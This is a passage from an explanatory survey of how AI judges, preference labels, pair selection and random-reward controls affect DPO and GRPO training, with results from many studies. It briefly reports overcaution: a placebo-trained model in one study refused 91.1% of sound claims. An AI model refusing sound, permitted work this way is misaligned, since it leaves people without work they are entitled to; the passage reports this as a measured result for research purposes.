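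Xu and colleagues try to correct patterned label errors by estimating the probability that each pair's label is flipped. The estimate uses the responses' lengths, how predictable they are under the policy, and the pair's current reward margin. The loss ignores a pair if this probability is 0.5 and reverses its label if the probability is higher. They prove that this loss has the same optimum as training on clean data if the estimated probabilities are right, which is hard to achieve in practice. If wrong labels tend to favour longer responses, for example, the method has to use those same labels to distinguish a length bias from a real preference for more detailed answers.

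In *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) replaced patterned errors with labels based on actual outcomes in Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations over many turns. Their judge sees two positions and predicts which will lead to the higher final score. In about a quarter of the pairs they sampled, the obvious clue, the current score, favoured the position that led to the worse outcome. They call these pairs scoreboard traps. To find out which position was better, they played saved positions to the end of the game several times and averaged the final scores.

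They then fine-tuned two 7B judges on the same pairs of positions, one with the outcomes as labels and the other with the preferences of GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model. On 600 new trap pairs, the outcome-trained judge was right 61.0% of the time and the preference-trained judge 39.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The preference-trained judge did slightly better than GPT-5.6-sol, which scored 33.0%, but it had still learned to rely on the scoreboard.

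The pattern of errors matters even when overall accuracy is the same. Language models ranked about 80% of the ordinary pairs correctly. If traps make up 26% of the pairs, a labeller with that accuracy on ordinary pairs and GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy on traps would be right roughly 68% of the time. Randomly flipping 32% of perfect labels would give the same overall accuracy, but a judge could still learn the right ranking from enough of those labels. With more labels from GPT-5.6-sol, it would only learn the scoreboard rule more firmly.

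This experiment trained only judges. The team used an outcome-trained judge to reward policies that play Freeciv, but it didn't train any policies with the preference-trained judge, so the effect of the replaced labels on play is unknown. Although the outcome-trained judge was more accurate, it wasn't always a better reward than the final score alone. When policies trained from positions with 80 turns left, the judge's reward improved their scores by 8.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the final-score reward. In the next phase, which covered the full 120-turn game, the gains were 2.8 and 2.9 points, respectively. The judge barely distinguished good positions from bad early in the game, and its ratings between turns 10 and 29 had a correlation of only about 0.1 with the final score.

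## The text of the chosen responses and the selection of pairs by score

A strong model can help train a policy by judging responses or by writing them. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They took prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with GPT-3.5. In the AI-feedback runs, they fine-tuned a base model on GPT-3.5's responses to 10% of the prompts. For each remaining prompt, they paired GPT-3.5's response with one from the fine-tuned model, had GPT-4 label the better one, and trained the model on these preferences with DPO. In the other runs, they used only supervised fine-tuning, on GPT-4's responses to all the prompts.

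Training with GPT-4's preference labels could raise the win rate by more than 10 points over SFT on GPT-3.5's responses, although Llama 7B gained much less. But SFT on GPT-4's responses matched or beat training with those labels for every base model. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

Sharma and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the judge and the teacher, the model that writes the SFT responses. A policy that has imitated GPT-3.5 still has a lot to learn from GPT-4's preferences. When GPT-4 also wrote the SFT responses, the feedback stage added little or nothing. In an artificial problem they constructed with 100 possible responses, the teacher's responses rank around the 80th percentile and the policy's around the 40th. Even after training on 500,000 correctly labelled pairs of its own responses, the policy is worse than one that imitates the teacher, because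 its samples contain almost nothing good enough to reinforce.

The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4's verdicts were worthless. In the feedback runs that started from GPT-3.5's responses, GPT-4 supplied only labels, so its writing can't explain the gain. The comparison is also harder to interpret because GPT-4 judged the outputs to produce the win rates, and this may have favoured both policies that imitated GPT-4 and policies trained on its preferences.

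Developers have since moved to stronger SFT data, so further imitation adds less. The Olmo 3 developers found that SFT on Qwen3 32B's responses lowered scores, while DPO with the same chosen responses raised them. The 2024 result therefore applies mainly to policies that learned from a weaker teacher than the judge.

### Chosen quality against the quality gap

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that DPO depends mostly on the quality of the chosen responses. Suppose that, for some prompt, the chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$. For two texts $y_1$ and $y_2$, the odds that $y_1$ is the chosen one are $\pi_w(y_1)\pi_l(y_2)$ to $\pi_w(y_2)\pi_l(y_1)$. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy's margin equals the logarithm of those odds, which gives

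$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Training therefore favours responses that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected. A bad response that rarely appears among the chosen already gets almost no probability, so making the rejected responses worse changes little. If $\beta=1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the best policy is $\pi_w$. Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen responses limit how good the policy can become.

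With the usual $\beta$ of about 0.1, however, the exponent is 10. Suppose the reference model explains things clearly half the time, and clear explanations make up 60% of the chosen responses and 40% of the rejected. The ratio of chosen to rejected frequency is 1.5 for clear responses and 0.67 for unclear ones. Raised to the tenth power, these become about 58 and 0.017, so the best policy is clear more than 99.9% of the time. Its responses are much better on average than the chosen ones, as delta learning predicts. The formula is compatible with both views.

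Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO can't change the probability of a response that never appears in the data. Their proof treats every response separately, whereas a language model uses the same weights for all of them. In the bold-heading experiment by Geng and colleagues, the policy wrote 81 headings after training on responses with two or three.

Another of their theorems covers runs in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the policy keeps writing new rejected ones. Early in training, the average update is close to

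$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The second term averages to zero when $y_l$ is a fresh sample from the policy, which leaves SFT on the chosen responses with a weak pull towards the reference model. In the experiments, this form of DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 37.6, and plain SFT on the same chosen responses raised it to 35.8. The theorem doesn't apply to delta learning, where another model writes the rejected responses and the second term doesn't vanish.

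For the main experiments, Pan and colleagues used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same checkpoint as Geng and colleagues. They collected five responses for each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, and a reward model ranked them as best, high, medium, low and worst. The table lists AlpacaEval 2 scores separately from the average of MMLU, IFEval, TruthfulQA and GSM8K.

| Training data (chosen over rejected) | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of the other four |
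|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Low over worst | 25.8 | 68.3 |
| Medium over worst | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| High over worst | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Best over worst | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| Best over low | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best over medium | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best over high | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| SFT on best | 35.8 | 68.1 |

On AlpacaEval 2, improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9. On the other four benchmarks, the same changes added about 3 and 2 points, so the chosen response dominates mostly on chat win rates. SFT on the best responses captured nearly all of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 but only half of it on the other benchmarks, so the contrast with a rejected response mattered more there.

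In the rows that reject the worst response, the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses grows as the chosen response improves. Pan and colleagues therefore built further datasets to separate the two effects. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the gap was roughly constant, while wider gaps added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical. Each one-point increase in chosen quality on the reward model's scale raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 2.3 to 4.0 points, compared with 0.3 to 0.9 for each one-point increase in the gap.

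This is compatible with the delta learning result. Both teams trained the same checkpoint with DPO, so neither the base model nor the loss explains their different emphasis. Geng and colleagues asked whether pairs of weak responses can help at all. In the table above, training the model to prefer the second-worst response to the worst produced more than half of the largest AlpacaEval 2 gain. This supports delta learning if the policy could already write better responses than those two, but the ranks alone don't show whether it could. Geng and colleagues also found that widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses stopped helping beyond a moderate size, which agrees with the small effect of the gap here.

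Studies still disagree about how much it helps to use chosen responses that are better than the policy's own. Geng and colleagues found that such responses added little to an average over eleven benchmarks, while Pan and colleagues saw large gains on AlpacaEval 2. Part of the difference may come from how each group selected the responses. Geng and colleagues changed which model wrote them, whereas Pan and colleagues picked individual responses that a reward model scored highly, and AlpacaEval's judge may favor the same qualities.

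### Pairing the best response with the worst

The reward model in that experiment affected training even before anyone labelled a pair, because it found the best of five responses. Many pipelines do the same by pairing the highest-scored response with the lowest. Suppose the quality of five responses follows a bell curve and the judge ranks them perfectly. In standard deviations, the averages are then:

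| Pair | Chosen response, above average | Quality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| Best and a random other | 1.16 | 1.45 |
| Best and worst | 1.16 | 2.33 |

If the judge's scores correlate at 0.5 with quality, all these expected values halve. Pan and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Khaki and colleagues in which pairing the best response with the worst worked about as well as pairing it with a random one. The chosen response is the same in both cases and only the gap differs, so this result also suggests that finding a good response matters more than finding a very bad one.

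### AIR: changing one stage at a time

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied in *AIR* how the scoring method, the prompts and the choice of response pairs affect DPO. They also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. For each prompt, they sampled four responses from the policy and four from other open models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored the responses on a scale from 0 to 9. Most experiments used 30,000 pairs and one pass over the data.

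The simplest judge prompt worked best. It asked the judge to score one response, with no guidelines or explanation, and the resulting policy averaged 43.45 on five benchmarks, up from 34.03 before training. Showing the judge two responses at once gave 41.47, and adding an explanation and a detailed list of questions gave 40.33. The simple prompt also worked best with a different judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. On UltraFeedback prompts, it led the best pairwise prompt by only 0.7 points. Using the judge's single most likely score beat averaging five sampled scores by 1.9 points.

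When He and colleagues compared judge prompts, they kept the instructions and the number of pairs the same but built the pairs from each prompt's scores. A different judge prompt can therefore change which responses are paired as well as which one is labelled better, so the differences between prompts don't measure label accuracy alone.

To select prompts, He and colleagues measured how much the scores of five models' responses varied. Prompts with low variance gave the best results, 2.2 points above those from prompts that two judges had rated as top quality. This is surprising, because low variance usually means small quality gaps. They think that small differences teach the policy finer distinctions. Another possibility is that low variance selects prompts that every model answers well, since most of the models averaged between 6 and 7.

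Moderate score margins worked better than small or large ones. Training on pairs whose scores differed by 2 or 3 gave results that were on average 1.29 points higher than training on pairs that differed by 1, and 5.42 points higher than training on pairs that differed by 4 or more. The absolute score of the chosen response had the largest effect. With the distribution of margins held constant, pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 gave results 9.35 points higher on average than pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less, and 17.1 points higher on ArenaHard, a set of difficult chat prompts.

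A pair with scores of 9 and 7 is therefore more useful than one with scores of 3 and 1, although both get the same ordinary DPO label. The policy's own responses averaged 6.69, so the chosen responses in the low group scored below the policy's average. But the comparison may also reflect the prompts, because high scores will be more common on prompts that models find easy or that have clear answers.

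He and colleagues then combined their findings step by step, using 14,000 pairs each time:

| Data | Average | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 34.03 | |
| Ordinary judged pairs | 40.37 | 6.34 |
| Scoring one response at a time | 42.15 | 1.78 |
| Moderate margins | 42.60 | 0.45 |
| High absolute scores | 43.96 | 1.36 |
| Mixing the policy's responses with others | 44.61 | 0.65 |
| Low-variance prompts | 45.68 | 1.07 |

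Selecting for high scores added only 1.36 points here because the 9.35-point difference was between the two extremes, and ordinary data already contains many good responses. The three steps that use scores to select data (margins, absolute scores and variance) added 2.88 of the 11.65 points, about a quarter of the total. Applying the steps in a different order could change each one's share. The other three quarters can't all be credited to the verdicts, because the ordinary pairs also add new text.

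Another experiment shows that training data can be bad even when its labels are accurate. When each pair had one response from the policy and one from another model, and either could be the chosen one, the trained policy averaged 29.39 on three benchmarks. The average fell to 23.37 when the chosen response always came from the policy, and to 15.88 when it always came from another model, slightly below the untrained policy's 16.87. In both of these datasets, the chosen responses had high scores and the rejected ones had low scores. He and colleagues suspect that the policy learned to recognise the source of a response instead of its quality. They add that the worst dataset also trained the policy to suppress its own responses.

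That result seems to conflict with the successful runs by Pan and colleagues, in which the rejected responses also came from the policy and the chosen ones didn't. The difference is probably that Pan and colleagues sampled new rejected responses during training. The effects of fresh samples cancel out on average near the start of training, but a fixed set keeps pushing the policy away from the same text.

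### DCRM: useful differences against all differences

A large score margin can come with many differences that have nothing to do with quality. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin, that takes this into account:

$$\text{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. The edit distance $e_\Delta$ is the number of token changes needed to turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities that the reference model gives the two responses. Suppose two pairs have the same reward margin of 0.03 but total distances of 100 and 500. The first pair's DCRM is about five times as high, because a larger share of the difference between its responses is useful.

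Huang and Goyal compared three ways of building pairs from the UltraFeedback prompts. In the first, one model wrote five responses and a reward model selected the best and the worst. In the second, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each wrote one response and the reward model labelled the better one. The third used the same pairs as the second but always labelled Gemma's response as the better one. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, for which the policy wrote the five responses in the first method.

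| Data | DCRM (scaled) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 12.57 | 8.90 |
| Policy's own responses, best over worst | 4.54 | 22.36 | 16.67 |
| Gemma and Mistral, reward-model labels | 1.13 | 14.13 | 10.55 |
| Gemma always over Mistral | 0.43 | 13.26 | 6.68 |

The last two rows use the same texts and pairing and differ only in the labels. The reward model's labels did better than the source labels, unlike GPT-4o's labels in the experiment by Geng and colleagues. Accuracy on GSM8K was 22.2% with the reward model's labels and 18.6% with the source labels, so the advantage wasn't limited to chat benchmarks. But the untrained policy scored 23.3%, so neither set of labels improved its mathematics.

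The measured advantage of the reward model's labels over source labels depends on the policy. When Gemma-2B was trained on Llama-3-8B and Mistral responses, its AlpacaEval score rose from 16.07 to 22.36 with the reward model's labels but only to 16.81 with source labels. For Llama-3.2-1B, Huang and Goyal report two different scores for the source-label run, 10.31 and 17.79. Both are below the 20.01 reached with the reward model's labels, and only the second exceeds the untrained score of 14.15.

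The reward model preferred Gemma's response to Mistral's in about 70% of pairs, so the source labels disagreed with it on about 30%. In Geng and colleagues' Qwen data, the source labels disagreed with GPT-4o on only 19.5% of pairs. Gemma also used more emojis and formatting symbols than Mistral, and training on the source labels made Llama-2-7B-Chat use more of them too.

Across all the training sets, DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward margin alone. DCRM's correlation was 0.49 on Arena-Hard and only 0.20 on MT-Bench, a test of longer conversations. These figures don't establish that DCRM causes the improvement. The policy's own responses tend to be close together, which raises DCRM, and they may be better training data for other reasons.

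Selecting new pairs from the same responses is a better test. Huang and Goyal chose the pair with the highest DCRM instead of pairing the best and worst responses. With the policies' own responses, this raised Llama-3.2-1B's AlpacaEval score from 22.80 to 24.77 but barely changed Llama-2-7B-Chat's, from 22.36 to 22.41. With Mistral's responses, it raised the two scores by 2.3 and 1.9 points, respectively. Minimising distance while ignoring the reward margin reduced Llama-2-7B-Chat's score to 14.81, because it also removed the useful differences. The pair with the widest reward margin is therefore not always the best choice, but the margin still matters a lot.

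### Random and active selection

DCRM and best-against-worst pairing require scores for every candidate response. Active selection aims to find informative pairs before judging, so that the judge labels only those. *Random Is Hard to Beat* tests a rule that first picks the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, then picks the pairs of responses to each prompt that differ most in $\beta h_\theta$, the policy's own implicit reward. It compares this rule with picking pairs at random.

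When pairs are selected at random, the judge still decides which response in each pair is better. Random pairs can therefore carry a strong signal, unlike pairs labelled by coin flip. If random selection does as well as active selection, that is not evidence against the judge's verdicts.

Random selection had the higher win rate in every comparison judged by a GPT-5 model. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy and GPT-5 as the judge, random pairs produced a 54.7% win rate against the starting model, and active selection produced 49.0%. The order was the same with GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano as judges. On harmlessness prompts judged by GPT-5-mini, random selection had the higher win rate for all three smaller policies, with the largest gap at 85.1% to 66.4%. But active selection preserved general ability slightly better in those runs, by 0.2 to 1.1 points of benchmark accuracy. The results were mixed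 when a strong reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, was the judge. Active selection had the higher average win rate in five of nine comparisons, including all three on UltraFeedback prompts, but all five leads were within the variation between seeds.

The rule's clearest benefit was preventing collapse when the judge was weak. On harmlessness prompts, with a small DeBERTa reward model as the judge, random selection cut Gemma-2B's benchmark accuracy by an average of 12.4 points, with a standard deviation of 14.1 across three seeds. Active selection cut it by 0.4. But this protection wasn't reliable. On UltraFeedback prompts with the same reward model, active selection cost Llama-3.2-3B an average of 9.4 points, while random selection added 1.1. With Skywork-Reward-V2 on the same prompts, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points under both methods.

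*Random Is Hard to Beat* suggests that careful selection adds little because the policy's own responses are already so informative. The selection rule itself may also be part of the problem. A large difference in implicit reward means that the policy already strongly favours one of the two responses. If the judge prefers the same response, DPO gives that pair little weight, so the label changes the policy little. The rule also takes about 20 times as long as random selection for each cycle of labelling and training.

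These experiments cover only one active selection rule and policies of up to 7B parameters. The ActiveUltraFeedback results showed that other rules can do much better or much worse than random picks, so whether active selection is worthwhile depends heavily on the rule.

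## Judge scores against random rewards when one model writes all the responses

When two models write the responses in a pair, a rule based on which model wrote each response can replace the judge. Such a rule can't rank responses in reinforcement learning with GRPO, because the policy writes every response in a group and they would all get the same score. Any ranking has to come from a judge, an answer key or a mechanical feature such as length. Imitation also can't explain much of an improvement, since the policy is trained on its own responses. The natural control is to replace the judge's scores with random numbers and keep everything else the same.

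In theory, a policy trained this way should go nowhere. Suppose a coin flip decides each reward, without regard to the text. Every response in the group is then equally likely to get each of the advantages, and the advantages sum to zero. For the first update this means

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{A}_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{A}_i\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\big]=0$$

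As with coin-flip labels under DPO, a single run with random rewards should change the untrained model only in random ways. In practice, some policies trained on random rewards have improved by more than 20 points, while others have barely changed.

### Coin flips against a judge on Qwen3-1.7B

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, ran this control alongside a judge built by their own company, FuturixAI. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on 5,584 problems from the MATH training set and changed only the reward between runs. Each of the 100 steps used 32 problems with eight responses per problem, or 25,600 responses in total. The random reward was 0 or 1 with equal probability.

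Their judge is a 27B model with an extra output layer, trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a probability for each option. It sees a problem and a response, but not the reference answer, and the reward is its probability that the final answer is correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor ask the question with the options in both orders, average the two probabilities to get $p$, and then adjust the result:

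$$r=\sigma\big(a\cdot\text{logit}(p)+b\big),\qquad \text{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

They fitted $a$ and $b$ on 1,024 labelled responses from other models, so that about 80% of responses with a reward of 0.8 would be correct. The fitted values, 1.036 and −0.556, turn a raw probability of 0.80 into a reward of 0.71.

They also trained a policy with an ordinary judge, which used the same 27B base model and prompt but read the probability from the model's next-word prediction. Its probabilities were averaged and adjusted in the same way, so comparing the two judges tests the effect of the extra output layer rather than of calibration.

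| Reward | MATH500 after training | Gain | Share of the gain, against random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2% | | |
| Random | 72.8% | +0.65 | |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | +3.35 | 81% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | +4.65 | 86% |
| Answer key | 76.9% | +4.75 | 86% |

The evaluation compared responses to the 500 test problems in MATH500 with reference answers, so no judge scored a model it had helped train. The random run's gain was not statistically significant. Training with the calibrated judge beat training with random rewards by 4.00 points, with a 95% interval of 2.05 to 6.05, and matched training with the answer key. The calibrated judge's lead of 1.30 points over the ordinary judge has an interval from −0.50 to 3.10, and Agnihotri and Kapoor make no claim about which of the two trains a better policy.

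The 86% figure is uncertain because each score is uncertain by about 1.8 points either way. If the judged gain stays at 4.65 points and the random run's gain moves by 1.8, the judge's share ranges from 47% to 125%. Halfway through training, the random run was 1.0 point below the untrained model and the calibrated judge's run was 1.7 points above it, which gives a share of 159%. Evaluating the same halfway checkpoint a second time raised its score by almost a point. The safe conclusion is that the judge's scores caused most of the gain in this run.

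Other measurements support the same conclusion. The policy trained with the calibrated judge solved 31 problems that the untrained model had never solved in four attempts, and failed to solve 15 that the untrained model had solved. Training with the answer key gained 32 problems and lost 12. Training with random rewards gained 25 and lost 22, as would happen if it changed the policy in no particular direction. The calibrated judge and the answer key also both raised the average response length from 837 tokens to about 1,050.

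Random rewards may have improved performance on the harder problems. The random run gained 2.6 points on levels 4 and 5 (p = 0.08), compared with 6.5 for the calibrated judge, and lost 1.5 points on levels 1 to 3. If the random run's gain on hard problems is real, the judge's scores account for only 60% of the 6.5-point gain there.

Coin flips are also not quite a matched control. In 57% of the training groups, the policy's eight responses were all right or all wrong. Both judges gave almost no usable signal in those groups because their scores were nearly constant. A fair coin produces eight identical rewards less than 1% of the time, so the random run updated the policy on nearly every group. This extra noise may have worsened the random run's results and made the judge's share look larger. Shuffling the judge's own scores within each group would have avoided this.

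Agnihotri and Kapoor trained one small policy on mathematics only, with one seed per reward. Their judge is about 16 times the size of the policy, and they acknowledge that much of the benefit may come from training a weak model with a stronger one. The judge's share of the benefit therefore includes any benefit from its greater knowledge of mathematics.

There is little comparable evidence outside mathematics. In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, Yin (2026) trained a 14B model to refuse to act on analyses whose evidence doesn't support their claims, first with SFT and then with GRPO on a judge's reward. Correct refusals rose from 25% to 100% of 40 cases, as rated by other models. But SFT alone had already reached 100%, so the judge's reward could not raise the score further. In a placebo run with mismatched claims and answers, correct refusals fell to 5%, and the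 model also refused 91.1% of sound claims. Because this control had learned to reject almost everything, outperforming it is weak evidence about the judge.

### Random rewards that added 21 points

A random-reward control is worth running because random rewards can raise a model's accuracy on their own. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and found that random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while rewards from the answer key raised it by 29.1. By the formula above, knowing which answers were right accounted for only 26% of the 29.1-point gain.

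Other uninformative rewards also worked. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quote figures from an early version of the work, in which rewarding answer format added 16.4 points and rewarding incorrect answers added 24.6. Someone who trained this policy with a poor judge and no control could easily have credited the judge with a 20-point gain.

*Spurious Rewards* explains the result by the way GRPO limits its updates. For each token (a word or piece of a word), GRPO uses the ratio $\rho$ of its probability under the current policy to its probability when the policy wrote the response. It then maximises

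$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\;\text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

where clip keeps $\rho$ between the two limits. With $\epsilon=0.2$, training stops raising a token once it is 1.2 times as likely as before, and stops lowering it once it is 0.8 times as likely. These limits affect common and rare tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach 1.2 times that, because probabilities end at 1, so nothing stops its rise. Its fall stops at 0.72. A token with a probability of 0.02 stops rising at 0.024. Over many random pushes, the policy therefore drifts towards what it already tends to do.

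Clipping can affect training only if the policy has changed since it generated the response. If a run makes only one update per batch, $\rho=1$ throughout and this drift can't occur. So whether random rewards help may depend on the number of updates per batch, which many reports of judge training don't discuss.

Training strengthened a useful habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which often works through a problem by writing code, although it can't run the code. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a commentary by one of the study's co-authors, reports that about 65% of responses reasoned this way before training and over 90% did after training on spurious rewards. Accuracy also rose. Strengthening habits that don't help with mathematics wouldn't improve accuracy, and Llama and OLMo 2 models did improve little or get worse with random rewards.

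### Contamination, prompts and model strength

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a different explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. If so, random rewards might raise the score by making memorised answers easier to retrieve. On newly generated calculation problems, which no model could have memorised, only correct rewards gave steady improvement.

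This is strong evidence that MATH-500 is a poor test for these models. Memory may not explain the whole gain, though, because long calculations also differ in kind from the MATH problems, and writing code may help less with them. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that the reported contamination covers test sets such as MATH-500 but not the training problems. That limits what the policy could have recalled during training, but it doesn't make the test score more trustworthy.

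The size of the gain also depends on the starting score. Chandak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the original team, reports that an irrelevant prompt improves Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt. If that figure is in percentage points, as the team's other gains are, it nearly equals the 21.4-point gain from random rewards. Much of that gain may therefore have been achievable by changing the prompt.

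This could explain why Qwen3-1.7B gained so little from random rewards even though it comes from the same family. It started at 72.2%, with a prompt that already asked for step-by-step reasoning and a marked final answer, so perhaps it had little room left for this kind of improvement. The two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

A third explanation is the strength of the model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that the clipping effect is too small to account for the gains, and reports gains on models outside the Qwen family. According to the paper, a more accurate policy writes fewer wrong responses, so random rewards reinforce fewer of them and do less damage. That explains why random rewards harm strong models less, but not why the models improve. The paper offers an explanation for the improvement based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability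 over possible tokens. Clipped updates with random rewards mainly change the entropy, and earlier work found that lowering entropy directly can improve reasoning without any feedback on correctness.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, treats the dispute as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. It also notes that the random-reward gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics contest. This is consistent with contamination, but the contest is also much harder, and a shift of habit may not be enough to solve its problems. Under all three explanations, measuring a judge's contribution on a test older than the policy can be misleading, because almost any reward can look useful on such a test.

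### Random rewards as a probe

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses random rewards to study the policy instead of the reward. The experiments include ample seeds and controls, and the results show how much a random-reward run depends on the initial policy.

The study first proves that random rewards give the policy no information about which answers are correct. Two runs with the same random draws but different answer keys produce the same responses, rewards and updates at every step, because training never uses the key. Any gain must come from what the policy and its prompts already contain. The proof requires that nobody uses the answers to select a run. Picking the seed with the best test score uses them, so only the average over seeds is a fair measure. Several of the study's graphs show the best seed.

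Mao and colleagues trained checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on newly generated school arithmetic problems, using four seeds for correct rewards and eight for random ones. Early in pre-training, both kinds of reward raised accuracy by only about half a point on average. The checkpoint from the end of pre-training started at 2.5% accuracy. Correct rewards raised that by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards raised it by 4.3. The next checkpoint came shortly after the start of mid-training, a stage with more selective and task-focused text. It started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points.

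Four of the eight runs in that average reached between 59.0% and 77.5%, while the others gained far less or nothing. Over the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three. One possible reason for the positive averages is that a policy at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but gain up to 86.5. Large changes in no particular direction could then raise the mean, provided the policy could readily shift to a much better way of answering.

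These problems were new, so memorised test answers can't explain the gains on them. Contamination probably isn't the whole explanation, then, though it could still account for much of what happened on MATH-500.

Another experiment separates the effect of the responses from the effect of the model being trained. Mao and colleagues had the last pre-training checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint each write a set of responses. They gave the responses random rewards and trained both checkpoints on each set, using the same rewards for both. The table gives mean gains over 16 runs.

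| Writer of the responses | Learner from the end of pre-training | Learner from mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | +0.6 | +4.5 |
| Mid-training | +2.9 | +13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set. Both learners had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance, so that number can't explain the difference. Mao and colleagues also take this result as evidence against the clipping account, but it is weaker evidence there, because clipping strengthens what each learner already favours and the two may well favour different things.

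A random-reward control therefore has to start from the same checkpoint as the judged run, and someone else's control is not a substitute, even if it used the same model family. These two checkpoints were only 5 billion training tokens apart, out of almost 4 trillion, but their random-reward gains on the same data differed by almost 11 points.

For the last controls, Mao and colleagues replaced every question with random tokens and trained with random rewards on 32 seeds, starting from a mid-training checkpoint with 20.5% accuracy. The best run reached 68.5% on real problems when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. When the whole prompt was random tokens, every evaluation stayed between 14.5% and 23%. So a policy can get better at mathematics without real problems or informative rewards, as long as the prompt specifies the kind of task. The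 researchers acknowledge that the cause may be superficial, such as the policy settling on a more reliable way of producing answers.

### How a policy can learn from its own verdicts

In all these cases a policy improved without learning anything from the reward. Self-judging raises a related puzzle, because the judge has no information that the policy lacks. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues used one model as both policy and judge, and the trained policy beat its predecessor far more often than it lost. If the model could identify the better response, why hadn't it written that one to begin with?

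Part of the answer follows from the product formula. A policy's own responses differ in quality, so a judge that beats chance can shift probability towards the better ones. This doesn't explain where a model that writes carelessly gets its skill at judging.

*Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) proposes the latent value hypothesis. Pre-training on a large part of the internet teaches a model much about what people consider harmful or helpful, but the model makes little use of this knowledge when it writes, because it learned to write by predicting all kinds of text. A judging prompt asks for the knowledge directly, and training on the verdicts then teaches the model to use it when writing.

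Young puts this into a linear model. Let $h$ be the list of numbers by which the model internally represents a prompt together with a response. There are three assumptions, each with its own direction in the space of such lists:

- The true safety of a response is $\langle h,v^*\rangle$ plus random noise, where the angle brackets multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.
- The log-probability that the policy writes the response is $\langle h,w\rangle$ plus a constant for the prompt.
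- The judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma\big(\langle h_1-h_2,\,v_c\rangle\big)$, where the judging prompt determines $v_c$.

The judge then acts like a reward of $\langle h,v_c\rangle$. Putting this reward into the formula for DPO's best policy changes the direction of writing from $w$ to $w+\lambda v_c$, with $\lambda=1/\beta$. For small $\lambda$, the average safety of the responses changes by about

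$$\lambda\,\langle\Sigma\,v_c,\,v^*\rangle$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the policy's own responses vary. If they vary equally in all directions, safety improves whenever $v_c$ points even slightly the same way as $v^*$.

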